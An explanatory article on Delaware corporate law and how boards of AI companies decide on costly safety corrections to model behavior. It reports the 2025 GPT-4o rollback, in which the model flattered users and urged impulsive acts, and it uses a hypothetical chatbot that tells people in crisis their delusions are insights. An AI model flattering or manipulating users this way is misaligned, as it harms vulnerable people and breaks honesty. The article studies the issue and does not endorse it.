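# Shareholder primacy, public benefit corporations and AI companies' decisions about model behavior

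## Boards, shareholders and corrections to model behavior

Shareholder primacy is the rule, or the belief, that directors must run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Lawyers disagree about how tightly it binds a board in practice. The question matters for artificial intelligence because a company may have to give up money to fix a problem with one of its models. It may need to retrain the model, restrict it, go back to an older version, delay a release or pull the product. The term "safety correction" covers any of these steps when taken because of how the model behaves or what it can do.

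The law in question is mostly Delaware's. A company's home state governs the relations between its shareholders and its directors, wherever the offices are, and a great many American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have made Delaware their legal home. Disputes go to the state's Court of Chancery, where judges called chancellors and vice chancellors sit without a jury, and on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. (Delaware lawyers write "stockholder" for "shareholder". The two words mean the same thing.)

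### Who decides

Shareholders own a company's stock, but under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting. By default, the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote and awards seats to the candidates with the most votes, even if they fall short of a majority. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director mid-term without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case shareholders normally need cause. A company can change much of this in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. For example, it can give one class of stock the right to fill particular seats.

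The directors, in turn, usually choose the chief executive and can dismiss them. In a recent example, three sisters held just over 60 percent of the company behind Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual sales. Their brother had run it profitably for nearly two decades and resisted any oversight. The sisters could not fire him directly. Over about five years they elected three outside directors, who came to form a majority of the board. Those directors suspended him and then dismissed him. Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, accepted that the brother was good at running stores but upheld his dismissal because directors may consider more than operating results.

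Between elections, directors do not have to do what shareholders want. In its 2013 *Trados* ruling, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, the Court of Chancery quoted a Delaware judge's remark that "Directors are not thermometers." Directors may make an unpopular decision if they honestly think it will benefit the shareholders.

Most decisions never reach the board. Directors meet occasionally and work largely from what managers tell them, and the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. At an AI company, managers and technical staff decide how much weight to give a training signal, what standing instructions to give a chatbot and whether a model's test results are good enough to release it. A question about model behavior tends to reach the board when the money or risk involved is unusually large, or when the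 chief executive would rather not decide alone.

### What directors owe, and what a court checks

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders two fiduciary duties, loyalty and care. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Back to Basics*, summarizes them as "Be faithful. Be informed." A director who votes to keep a harmful feature because of a private stake in the firm that supplies it has breached the duty of loyalty, and one who votes without opening the safety report may have breached the duty of care. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide for general readers, loyalty also forbids directors to have the company break the law, however profitable that would be.

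Delaware judges distinguish what directors are supposed to do (the standard of conduct) from the test a court later applies to their decisions (the standard of review). Much of the confusion about shareholder primacy comes from treating the two as the same.

Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, restated the strict standard of conduct for ordinary corporations, under which directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for the benefit of its shareholders. Employees, customers and the public can be "a means, but not an end", in Will's words. A board may therefore spend money on protecting users because injured users sue and frightened ones leave, but it is not supposed to do so simply because the users matter. Will defends this standard on the ground that a board is accountable to nobody if it can excuse any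 decision by pointing to some group that gained from it.

A company can choose a different standard by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside profit. OpenAI's operating company is a PBC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). Anthropic is also one, as the programmer Willison (2026) notes. Elon Musk's xAI started as a PBC in Nevada but dropped the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

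The standard of review is considerably more lenient than the standard of conduct, and the court in *Trados* held that this is true in every type of case. Under the duty of care, for example, directors should inform themselves with reasonable care before they approve a launch. But a shareholder who challenges an ordinary launch decision on this ground has to show gross negligence, so a board that informed itself fairly poorly can still win. Cook explains that gross negligence in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness.

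The softness comes from the business judgment rule, the court's presumption that an informed, disinterested, good-faith board decision is valid. If a board spends a billion dollars training a model that nobody buys, a judge who finds no conflict of interest and no recklessness will ask only whether the plan was rational, not whether it was wise. Will defends the rule on the grounds that judges are not businesspeople, and that directors who expected a lawsuit after every failed venture would stop taking risks, which would leave shareholders worse off too. The rule no longer protects directors when they have a personal stake in the decision. If a majority of the board has a conflict, the directors may have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Courts apply an intermediate test, enhanced scrutiny, in certain situations where even honest directors face temptation, such as the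 sale of the company.

These disputes often involve derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors. In 1995 Disney hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president, then fired him fourteen months later with a severance package worth about $130 million. Several shareholders brought a derivative suit. Because the injury in such a case is to the company, any damages go to the company. The Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders* subchapter requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed conduct (or to have inherited it, say, from someone who did).

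The Disney shareholders also alleged waste, meaning a decision so one-sided that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. They lost on every claim after a 37-day trial and more than nine years of litigation. The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006) that Disney owed Ovitz the money under his contract, and that the contract had a rational purpose when Disney signed it, which was to tempt him away from an agency that paid him over $20 million a year. Cook adds that a decision is waste only if the company gets "nothing whatsoever for what it gave". Badly overpaying a president who did not work out does not meet that test, though giving $130 million to a stranger might.

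The last term is exculpation. The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter lets a company include a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Directors who skimmed the safety report before approving a disastrous launch would then owe no damages, but those who knew the launch was illegal could still have to pay, because no clause can excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. The clause can also cover senior officers, but not in a suit on the corporation's behalf, so the executives who decide most questions of model behavior have less protection than the board.

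Together, these rules make a board's duty to shareholders demanding in principle but hard to enforce against honest directors who informed themselves before deciding. How much that matters depends on what safety corrections involve in practice.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Sunday night the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

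The cause lay in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer scores them using several reward signals (such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked fine alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more bluntly that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thought too little about how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time.

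Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the model scored well on automated tests, none of which measured flattery, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and launched the model, then said a week later that this was "the wrong call". It promised to treat behavior problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

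OpenAI's rollback of the flattering model is a weak test of shareholder primacy. OpenAI describes a staff review and a launch decision but does not mention the board. There is also no sign that the correction cost much, since the older model was still available. The A/B test is more troubling because it favored the flattering model on what users liked, which is roughly what they pay for. If the flattery had been slightly subtler, it might have stayed in the product for a year and added to the company's reported growth.

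### A correction that costs $300 million a year

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot that habitually flatters its users, and nobody catches the problem early. A year later, the staff establish that the habit brings in $300 million a year, because flattered users subscribe and stay subscribed, and that it harms some of them. The chatbot tells people in a mental health crisis that their delusions are insights, and others make ruinous decisions with its encouragement. Engineers can train the habit out, but the finance team expects the company to lose the whole $300 million a year if they do. The chief executive asks the board to approve the correction.

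In the simplest case, no director has a personal stake in the decision, the directors have read both the revenue estimate and the evidence of harm, and no statute or regulator requires the company to act. Whether the company is an ordinary Delaware corporation or a public benefit corporation, someone may complain about whatever the board does.

A shareholder could complain that the board corrected too much. Suppose the directors approve the fix, annual revenue drops by $300 million, and the share price falls. The loss is more than twice the Disney severance and recurs every year. The shareholder brings a derivative suit, arguing that the directors gave away the company's money for the good of its users, and that this was disloyal, wasteful, or both. The directors would probably answer that a chatbot that harms its customers is bad business in the long run, because lawsuits and lost trust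 would eventually cost more than the flattery earns. The case is harder if the directors don't believe this and say openly that they accepted a permanent loss because hurting people is wrong.

The opposite complaint is that the board corrected too little. If the directors reject a fix, or choose a mild one that keeps most of the revenue, and more users are harmed, a shareholder could object on financial grounds that the directors ignored a known danger that later led to expensive settlements. In a PBC, a shareholder could also object that the directors neglected the people and the public benefit they were bound to weigh. The harmed users have the best reason to make that second argument. They can sue over their own injuries, but a derivative suit belongs to shareholders, and in a PBC only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance.

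## Ordinary corporations: the Craigslist and Meta rulings

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) groups Google DeepMind's stated mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", with similar promises from OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, as is Meta, and a mission statement alone does not change the duties of an ordinary corporation's directors. Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the motto had no legal force, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

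The law almost never forces an ordinary corporation to choose profit over a safety correction, but directors have to be careful about the reasons they give. The two most useful Delaware rulings, neither of which involves AI, concern Craigslist, whose controllers did not want to make more money, and Meta, where a shareholder thought the directors were making money at everyone else's expense.

### Craigslist and its free ads

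In 2010 Craigslist had about 34 employees and ran the most popular classified-ads site in the United States. Nearly all the ads were free. The company charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chancellor Chandler (2010) found after a trial that the founder, Craig Newmark, and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran the company largely as a community service. Together they owned about 72 percent of the stock. eBay owned the rest. It had bought a third shareholder's stake in 2004 for $32 million, half of which went to Newmark and Buckmaster.

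The deal allowed eBay to compete with Craigslist, and in June 2007 it launched a rival site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. After six months of talks with their lawyers, they used their control of the board to hit back in three ways:

- They staggered the directors' terms, so that eBay could no longer fill a board seat with its own votes.
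- They offered new stock to any shareholder who gave Craigslist the first chance to buy their existing shares. They took the offer themselves and eBay declined it, so eBay's stake shrank from 28.4 to 24.9 percent.
- They adopted a rights plan, which lawyers also call a poison pill. If eBay bought more stock, or if an outsider acquired more than about 15 percent, the other shareholders could buy new shares for almost nothing and so dilute the offender. In practice, eBay could not sell its whole stake to a single buyer.

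Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way to protect Craigslist's culture after their deaths. They said their heirs might sell to eBay, which would abandon the site's public-service mission and charge for far more of it.

A board can use a poison pill to protect itself at the shareholders' expense, so Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny, which required Newmark and Buckmaster to prove that they were pursuing a proper corporate goal by reasonable means. Chandler did not accept that Craigslist's free ads reflected a distinct culture. He considered them a sales tactic, because they draw a crowd that employers and apartment brokers pay to reach. He found that the two men had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. The pill would not have served their stated goal anyway, because they could keep the site as it was for as long as they held a majority, whether or not eBay sold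 its shares.

Those findings were enough to strike down the pill, but Chandler went further. He accepted that Newmark and Buckmaster sincerely believed Craigslist should not be in the business of maximizing shareholders' wealth, and he admired their wish to serve communities. But they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. He said that directors of such a company must act to promote its value for its shareholders, and that the "Inc." in its name "has to mean at least that". He added that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only shareholders affected.

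This passage is the best authority for the view that Delaware law compels profit-seeking, but the result of the case was more modest. Chandler canceled the pill and the stock offer but let the staggered board stand. eBay did not ask him to make Craigslist charge for its ads, and he did not. He also wrote that under the business judgment rule, the court's usual deference to honest and informed boards, judges do not question a board's rational belief that higher wages, a charitable gift or a particular culture will eventually pay off for shareholders.

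The free ads probably qualified. Buckmaster testified that the company's success depended on its mission, and the site's popularity made that plausible. But when he and Newmark adopted the poison pill, they had not seriously examined how it would help shareholders. Retraining a chatbot is much more like keeping ads free than like deciding who may buy the company's stock.

### Meta and the rest of the economy

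The Meta case involved the opposite complaint. James McRitchie, a well-known shareholder advocate, sued Meta's directors and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, with the support of a nonprofit called The Shareholder Commons, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). McRitchie relied heavily on press reports about leaked internal documents. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

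Two of them describe something very close to refusing a safety correction. Meta's research indicated that heavier use of Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and the company decided not to act because young users were vital to its revenue. Meta also changed Facebook's algorithm to promote reshared posts after user engagement fell. According to internal memos, engagement rose and Facebook became "an angrier place". Zuckerberg refused changes that would have reduced the damage but also lowered engagement.

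McRitchie argued that these choices were good for Meta but bad for most of its shareholders. Institutions owned 75 percent of the publicly traded shares, and large institutions spread their investments across the market, so their returns depend mostly on the economy as a whole.

Suppose, for example, that the flattering chatbot's $300 million a year is all profit, but the bad decisions it encourages cost other companies $500 million. A fund that owns one percent of every company gains $3 million from the flattery and loses $5 million. McRitchie wanted directors to decide with such a fund in mind. He also argued that Meta's directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock, and should therefore have to prove that their decisions were fair.

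Meta's lawyers agreed that its directors put Meta first and said the law required this. Laster dismissed the case on that ground. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of other stocks, as employees or as members of the public.

He conceded that no Delaware court had ever openly said so, but he thought many rulings made sense only on that assumption. For example, judges reviewing a merger ask whether the seller's shareholders received a good price, but never whether those shareholders also own stock in the buyer, in which case a high price would merely move money between their own holdings. Laster also thought McRitchie's rule could do harm. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who note that a fund with stakes in several competitors may profit if they all cut output and raise prices. Directors who served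 such a fund would have a reason to join in.

Laster wrote that a company that does enough damage becomes a "pariah" and will not create lasting value for its shareholders. In his view, directors should therefore consider the company's effect on society, but their reason should be what the damage will eventually cost the company.

For an AI company's board, then, it matters whether a harm falls on the company's users or on other people. The board can count harm to users as a business cost. But when a model is unusually good at writing scam messages, the people who lose their savings are not customers, and few will ever learn which model was used. The board may still restrict the model to protect the company's reputation or to head off regulation. If the directors honestly conclude that none of the harm will hurt the company, and no law forbids what it is doing, they have no reason under the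 ordinary standard of conduct to give up the revenue.

Laster took this problem seriously, but he thought legislators and regulators should solve it. He noted that Delaware is only one of fifty states, with about a million people, and that companies that disliked strict rules could incorporate elsewhere. Delaware corporate law does support regulators in one important way, because directors who knowingly break the law for profit breach their duty of loyalty. Laster rejected the argument of some economists and lawyers that a company should break a regulation whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. So if a statute bans a certain kind of model behavior, the board has to stop it, even at a cost of $300 million a year.

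Companies can also choose a different rule. Laster drafted sample charter clauses that would have directors manage a company for the benefit of diversified investors. Shareholders who buy into such a company know which rule its directors must follow.

### When the company is for sale

The duty to shareholders is much harder to escape when a board sells control of the company. The rule comes from a 1980s takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon, which Laster retells. Pantry Pride offered $47.50 a share and kept raising its bid. Revlon's directors fended it off at first, partly by swapping some of the shareholders' stock for notes, a form of debt. After Pantry Pride had raised its bid to $56.25 and said it would top any offer from another bidder, Forstmann Little, the directors agreed to sell to Forstmann for $57.25 on terms that effectively ended the auction. The deal appealed to them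 partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes, which had fallen.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that Revlon's directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided to sell the company, they were "auctioneers" who had to get the best price for the shareholders. The noteholders were entitled only to what their contract gave them. This was a strict result, since many of the noteholders had been shareholders only weeks earlier and probably still owned some stock.

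Imagine that two bidders want to buy an ordinary AI company for cash. One offers $50 a share and promises to keep the safety restrictions on its models. The other offers $51 and plans to remove them. If both bids are equally likely to go through, and both plans are legal, the directors have to take the $51. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook quotes, wrote that a board in this position cannot consider which bidder would be the more responsible steward. (The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom.)

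The rule does not oblige a board to sell the company. In a dispute over the gas supplier Airgas, the Court of Chancery let the directors keep refusing a bid well above the market price because they believed in good faith that the company was worth more in the long run. An AI company's directors could also refuse such a bid if they held the same belief about their company in good faith.

Twitter had a declared mission and for years had professed commitments to its employees and to a set of core values. In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) studied the negotiations over its 2022 sale to Elon Musk and concluded that Twitter's leaders disregarded these commitments and considered only shareholders' interests and their own. According to Board Agenda, the board accepted Musk's bid and then went to court to force the sale through. Musk made large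 job cuts after taking over.

Bebchuk and colleagues saw the episode as support for their view that corporate mission statements are mostly for show, but they did not accuse the directors of breaking the law. As a commentator observed in *The Horror! The Horror!*, Twitter's promises conflicted with the directors' legal duties. The case is weaker evidence about companies that are not for sale, where directors have far more room to keep such promises if they want to.

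### Strine, Stout and the $300 million

Strine is also the best-known defender of the view that the law requires ordinary corporations to make profit their ultimate goal. In a 2015 article that Laster quotes, he wrote that "within the limits of their discretion, directors must make stockholder welfare their sole end". He thought that people who pretend boards are already free to put workers or the environment first distract from the regulation that would actually protect them. Since leaving the bench he has grown more sympathetic to reforming corporate law itself and would like to see many more public benefit corporations, but he has not changed his mind about what the law currently requires.

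Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, disagreed. In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), she argued that the business judgment rule leaves directors of a public company free to pursue almost any lawful aim, with a narrow exception for sales of control. She thought it made little sense to say that the law requires directors to maximize profit when judges will not enforce the requirement. She also urged law schools to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*, the 1919 Michigan case that contains the most famous statement of the profit rule.

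The two disagree less than it seems, because Strine is mostly describing the standard of conduct and Stout the more lenient standard of review. Laster gives an example of how both can be right. A company was about to sell one of its two business units in a deal that would bring in roughly $700 a share. Before the sale closed, its board used a contractual right to buy out retired employees at $162.46 a share, which left an extra $60 million for the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the buyout. But the company could carry on after the sale, so Laster thought the board could also have let the retirees keep their shares if it believed this generosity would make current employees work harder and stay longer. The business judgment rule would have protected either decision.

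Similarly, suppose the directors approve the correction to the flattering chatbot because they expect lawsuits, lost trust and new regulation to cost more over the next decade than the flattery earns, and they record this reasoning. A shareholder who sues them has a very weak case. Even if the forecast turns out to be badly wrong, a judge will not redo the calculation if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and believed what they wrote. Strine would say that the directors had done their duty, and Stout would say that they could have approved the correction without the forecast.

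Suppose the minutes instead record that the company will lose $300 million every year, that the directors see no benefit of any kind to the company, and that they approve the correction because hurting people is wrong. Strine would call this a breach. Chandler's ruling supports him, because Chandler rejected a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" aimed at something other than the company's economic value. Laster explains that the duty of loyalty includes good faith, so directors must be trying to increase the value of the firm. If a court found bad faith, an exculpation clause would not protect them.

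Someone on Stout's side could answer that Chandler was reviewing a poison pill under a tougher test, and that the directors had aimed it at one shareholder. Neither Chandler nor Laster held anyone liable for making a product safer. That is a fair reply, and nobody can be sure how a court would treat the candid board. But a board has little reason to take that risk. A chatbot that encourages delusions in people with mental illness is an obvious source of lawsuits, so the directors can nearly always give a sincere business reason alongside the moral one.

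Courts give the same deference to a board that rejects the correction. After the Meta ruling, a shareholder cannot win by showing that the flattery costs the rest of the economy more than it earns the company. The shareholder would have to prove something else, such as that the directors knowingly broke the law or ignored warnings that their oversight duty required them to heed. An ordinary corporation's board is therefore in most cases about as free to leave the chatbot alone as to fix it.

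### Pressure without a lawsuit

Shareholders have ways other than lawsuits to push a board toward profit, and these probably matter more than the threat of a judgment. Before eBay arrived, Craigslist's third shareholder was Phillip Knowlton, who began demanding in 2002 that the site charge for more of its services. His lawyer sent Newmark and Buckmaster a list of alternatives, including selling his stake to a competitor, which the list labeled "non-friendly persuasion". Knowlton then looked for buyers and sold the stake to eBay.

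Newmark and Buckmaster could accept this because they held a majority of the votes. Directors without the support of a majority are at greater risk, since shareholders who wanted the $300 million can replace them at the next annual meeting.

Zuckerberg owned only 13.6 percent of Meta when McRitchie sued, but most of his shares carried ten votes each, which gave him a majority of the votes. Outside investors could neither force him to give up revenue to make Instagram safer nor vote him out if he did. At the 2022 annual meeting, Meta's board opposed four shareholder proposals about harms the company's business might cause, including one on mental health, and cited $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie pointed out that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own stock in 2021.

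Pay is a less visible influence, because it ties the wealth of directors and executives to the stock price. Meta's guidelines required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock, and directors who were also employees to own at least $4 million. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, held almost $290 million. Executives also received large stock grants. Suppose investors value the chatbot company at ten times its annual revenue. The correction would then reduce its market value by about $3 billion, and an executive with 0.1% of the stock would lose $3 million on paper.

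McRitchie called this a conflict of interest, but Delaware judges generally think directors who own stock have the right incentives because they gain and lose along with the other shareholders. A director with millions in company stock can therefore vote against the correction and still count as disinterested, so the business judgment rule applies.

Takeovers add to the pressure, because a company that passes up profit is worth more to a buyer who would pursue that profit. eBay's managers wanted Craigslist largely for what they called its "tremendous untapped monetization potential", and only the two men's majority prevented a takeover. An AI company with scattered shareholders would be more vulnerable. If its share price fell after the correction, a buyer could offer the shareholders a premium, take control and bring the flattery back.

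The directors could resist the bid, but their tactics would face enhanced scrutiny, and they would have to show that they reasonably thought the company was worth more than the offer. Arguing that the buyer's chatbot would hurt people would not be enough. If they put the company up for sale, the Revlon rule would require them to take the best price, even if it came from the buyer who planned to undo the correction.

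## The duty to watch over safety: Blue Bell and Boeing

Some pressures on a board do not favor profit. One is the directors' oversight duty, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety risks to the board, and to heed those reports. Lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Court of Chancery ruling about a health care company of that name.

Chief Justice Strine (2019) explained in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or they can have one and consciously ignore the red flags it raises. Either counts as bad faith, and therefore disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect them.

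Directors who honestly try to oversee the company and fail are not liable. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors of a bank that had paid $50 million because its employees did not comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. The board had put compliance procedures in place, and the directors were not liable just because those procedures failed. The judge in the original Caremark case called a claim that directors failed in their oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

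### Listeria in the ice cream

Blue Bell Creameries is one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015 its products spread listeria bacteria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it sold, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept a private equity investment, which diluted existing shareholders. One of them brought a derivative suit.

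According to the complaint, inspectors found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons in 2009 and a spider's web near the ingredients in 2010, and managers knew that Blue Bell had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The shareholder obtained the board's minutes, which showed no discussion of listeria until after the first recall, in February 2015. Before that, the directors' only recorded discussion of food safety came in September 2014, when an executive told them that an outside audit had gone well.

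The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim. Blue Bell had safety manuals, an outside laboratory and regular government inspections, so the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly, which is not enough to support such a claim.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision because all of these controls belonged to management. Blue Bell made essentially one product, and food safety was "mission critical" to the company, but the board itself had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass on important reports. The directors answered that managers did brief them on "operational issues". Strine pointed out that managers do this at practically every board meeting of every company, so the duty would mean nothing if such briefings were enough to meet it.

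The court did not find the directors liable. It assumed that the allegations were true and allowed the shareholder to gather evidence.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that pushed the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Pension funds that owned Boeing stock sued its directors and officers on the company's behalf. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, acknowledged that treating shareholders as victims too might seem callous, but the claim was about their losses and the company's. Directors have a duty to oversee safety because an unsafe product can ruin the company that makes it, so the duty protects the public only indirectly.

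Boeing's board had five committees, none of them responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety from the plane's development until regulators grounded it. A former director said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

Because the claim belonged to Boeing, its board would normally have decided whether to sue. Shareholders can bypass the board only if they give specific reasons to think that most of the directors could not decide impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Zurn held that the pension funds had done this under both parts of the test, by adequately alleging that the board had no system for reporting on safety and that the directors had ignored a red flag.

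The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money, which went to Boeing after lawyers' fees. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the pension funds, calls this the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in a Delaware court. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) put the crashes' cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion, so the settlement equaled only about 1 percent of it.

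The other terms required Boeing to create a board committee on aerospace safety that would receive regular reports from a new safety organization inside the company. At least three directors had to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board. The Columbian reports that Boeing also agreed to set up an ombudsperson program for engineers who do safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

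In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, in a case that arose after McDonald's dismissed its head of human resources amid allegations of sexual misconduct. Officers must watch for serious problems within their own areas and report red flags to their superiors or the board. At an AI company, a technology chief who hid alarming test results from the board could face a claim even if the directors did not. Shareholders would still have to ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. In the 737 MAX case, their claim against Boeing's officers failed because they had done neither.

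### A board that was paying attention

The same judge has since shown how narrow the duty is. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had closed the plug without an inspection or any record that it had been opened. Federal regulators audited Boeing and alleged 97 cases of noncompliance. Pension funds sued again, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of red flags and approved production schedules that the factories could not meet safely.

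By this time the board had the committee and the reports that the settlement required. The board discussed safety at every meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The plaintiffs devoted 95 pages of their complaint to warnings from these reports. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, agreed and dismissed the case, unwilling to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

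One fairly serious warning was that Boeing employees were wrongly certifying that they had completed required steps or inspections. The board's audit committee received reports about the problem in 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 the company admitted that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because managers were investigating the causes and retraining staff. A board can apparently watch a compliance problem persist for years without breaching its duty, as long as someone is really trying to fix it.

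Delaware judges also distinguish legal risk from business risk. Directors may not choose to break the law, but they have wide discretion over which lawful risks to take. The plaintiffs did not claim that Boeing's production targets were themselves illegal, so they were business decisions. Zurn contrasted Boeing with Massey Energy, a mining company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs.

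The distinction also protected the board of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had corrupted one of its updates and used it to break into the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2022, noting that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk. The judge thought such liability was possible, but only in an extreme case.

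Several oversight claims survived in the two years after the Blue Bell ruling, but the court has dismissed a number of others since 2023, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). Such claims can still survive in heavily regulated industries. In September 2025, for example, the court refused to dismiss claims against directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, Jenner & Block reported.

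### When a safety framework becomes law

Since a plaintiff usually has to show that the company broke a law, new AI statutes can change what directors owe shareholders. The most important so far is California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish and annually update a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks (ZwillGen, 2025). They must also follow the protocols they write (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

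SB 53 may make it illegal for a developer to ignore its own safety framework, which was previously mainly a broken promise. Directors who knowingly allow this could face a claim for bad faith. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* notes that nearly all the leading developers are Delaware corporations with operations in California, so both states' rules apply to the same boards. It also cautions that a missed report to California would not prove bad faith by itself. A plaintiff would have to show what the directors knew and what they did about it.

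No Delaware court has yet given a final ruling on how the oversight duty applies to AI, according to the law firm Akerman. The two AI-related derivative suits that *The D&O Diary*, a blog about directors' liability, covered in 2026 concern copyright rather than dangerous models. On April 24 a shareholder sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former officers and directors over the company's alleged use of copyrighted works (*The D&O Diary*, 2026). The shareholder alleges that the share price fell by more than 25 percent after the first copyright suits. A similar suit in July accused Microsoft's directors and officers of causing "widespread violation of the copyright laws" (*The D&O Diary*, 2026). Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so Delaware law does not govern that case directly. Copyright is a natural place for shareholders to start because it is a law that the company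 may have broken.

Commentators disagree about whether the duty should cover the dangers of frontier models. The Stanford Law School post argues that it already covers companies whose AI systems rewrite their own code or training procedures with little human review. Such a company might turn off the system's logs or drop human approvals to save money. If directors were warned that this would make the system impossible to monitor, and went ahead without demanding adequate controls, the post argues that a plaintiff could plausibly allege bad faith. A guest essay on The D&O Diary argues more broadly that the more critical a risk is to the business, the less a board can let managers decide what to report.

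There are also good reasons for caution. The Blue Bell case involved a physical danger in a heavily regulated industry, and the Stanford Law School post concedes that Delaware courts have not automatically treated software risks the same way. Judges also worry about hindsight, since almost any gamble looks reckless after it fails. Yehonatan Shiman's September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, describes an $8 billion case against Meta's leaders in July 2025 as perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to reach trial.

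The worry about hindsight is serious when a plaintiff challenges the board's decision to release a model, because experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, and a director who sincerely believed the optimists did not act in bad faith. The worry is a much weaker reason to let a board go without safety reports, because a court does not need to decide how dangerous the model was to check whether the directors arranged to receive test results.

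### The flattering chatbot again

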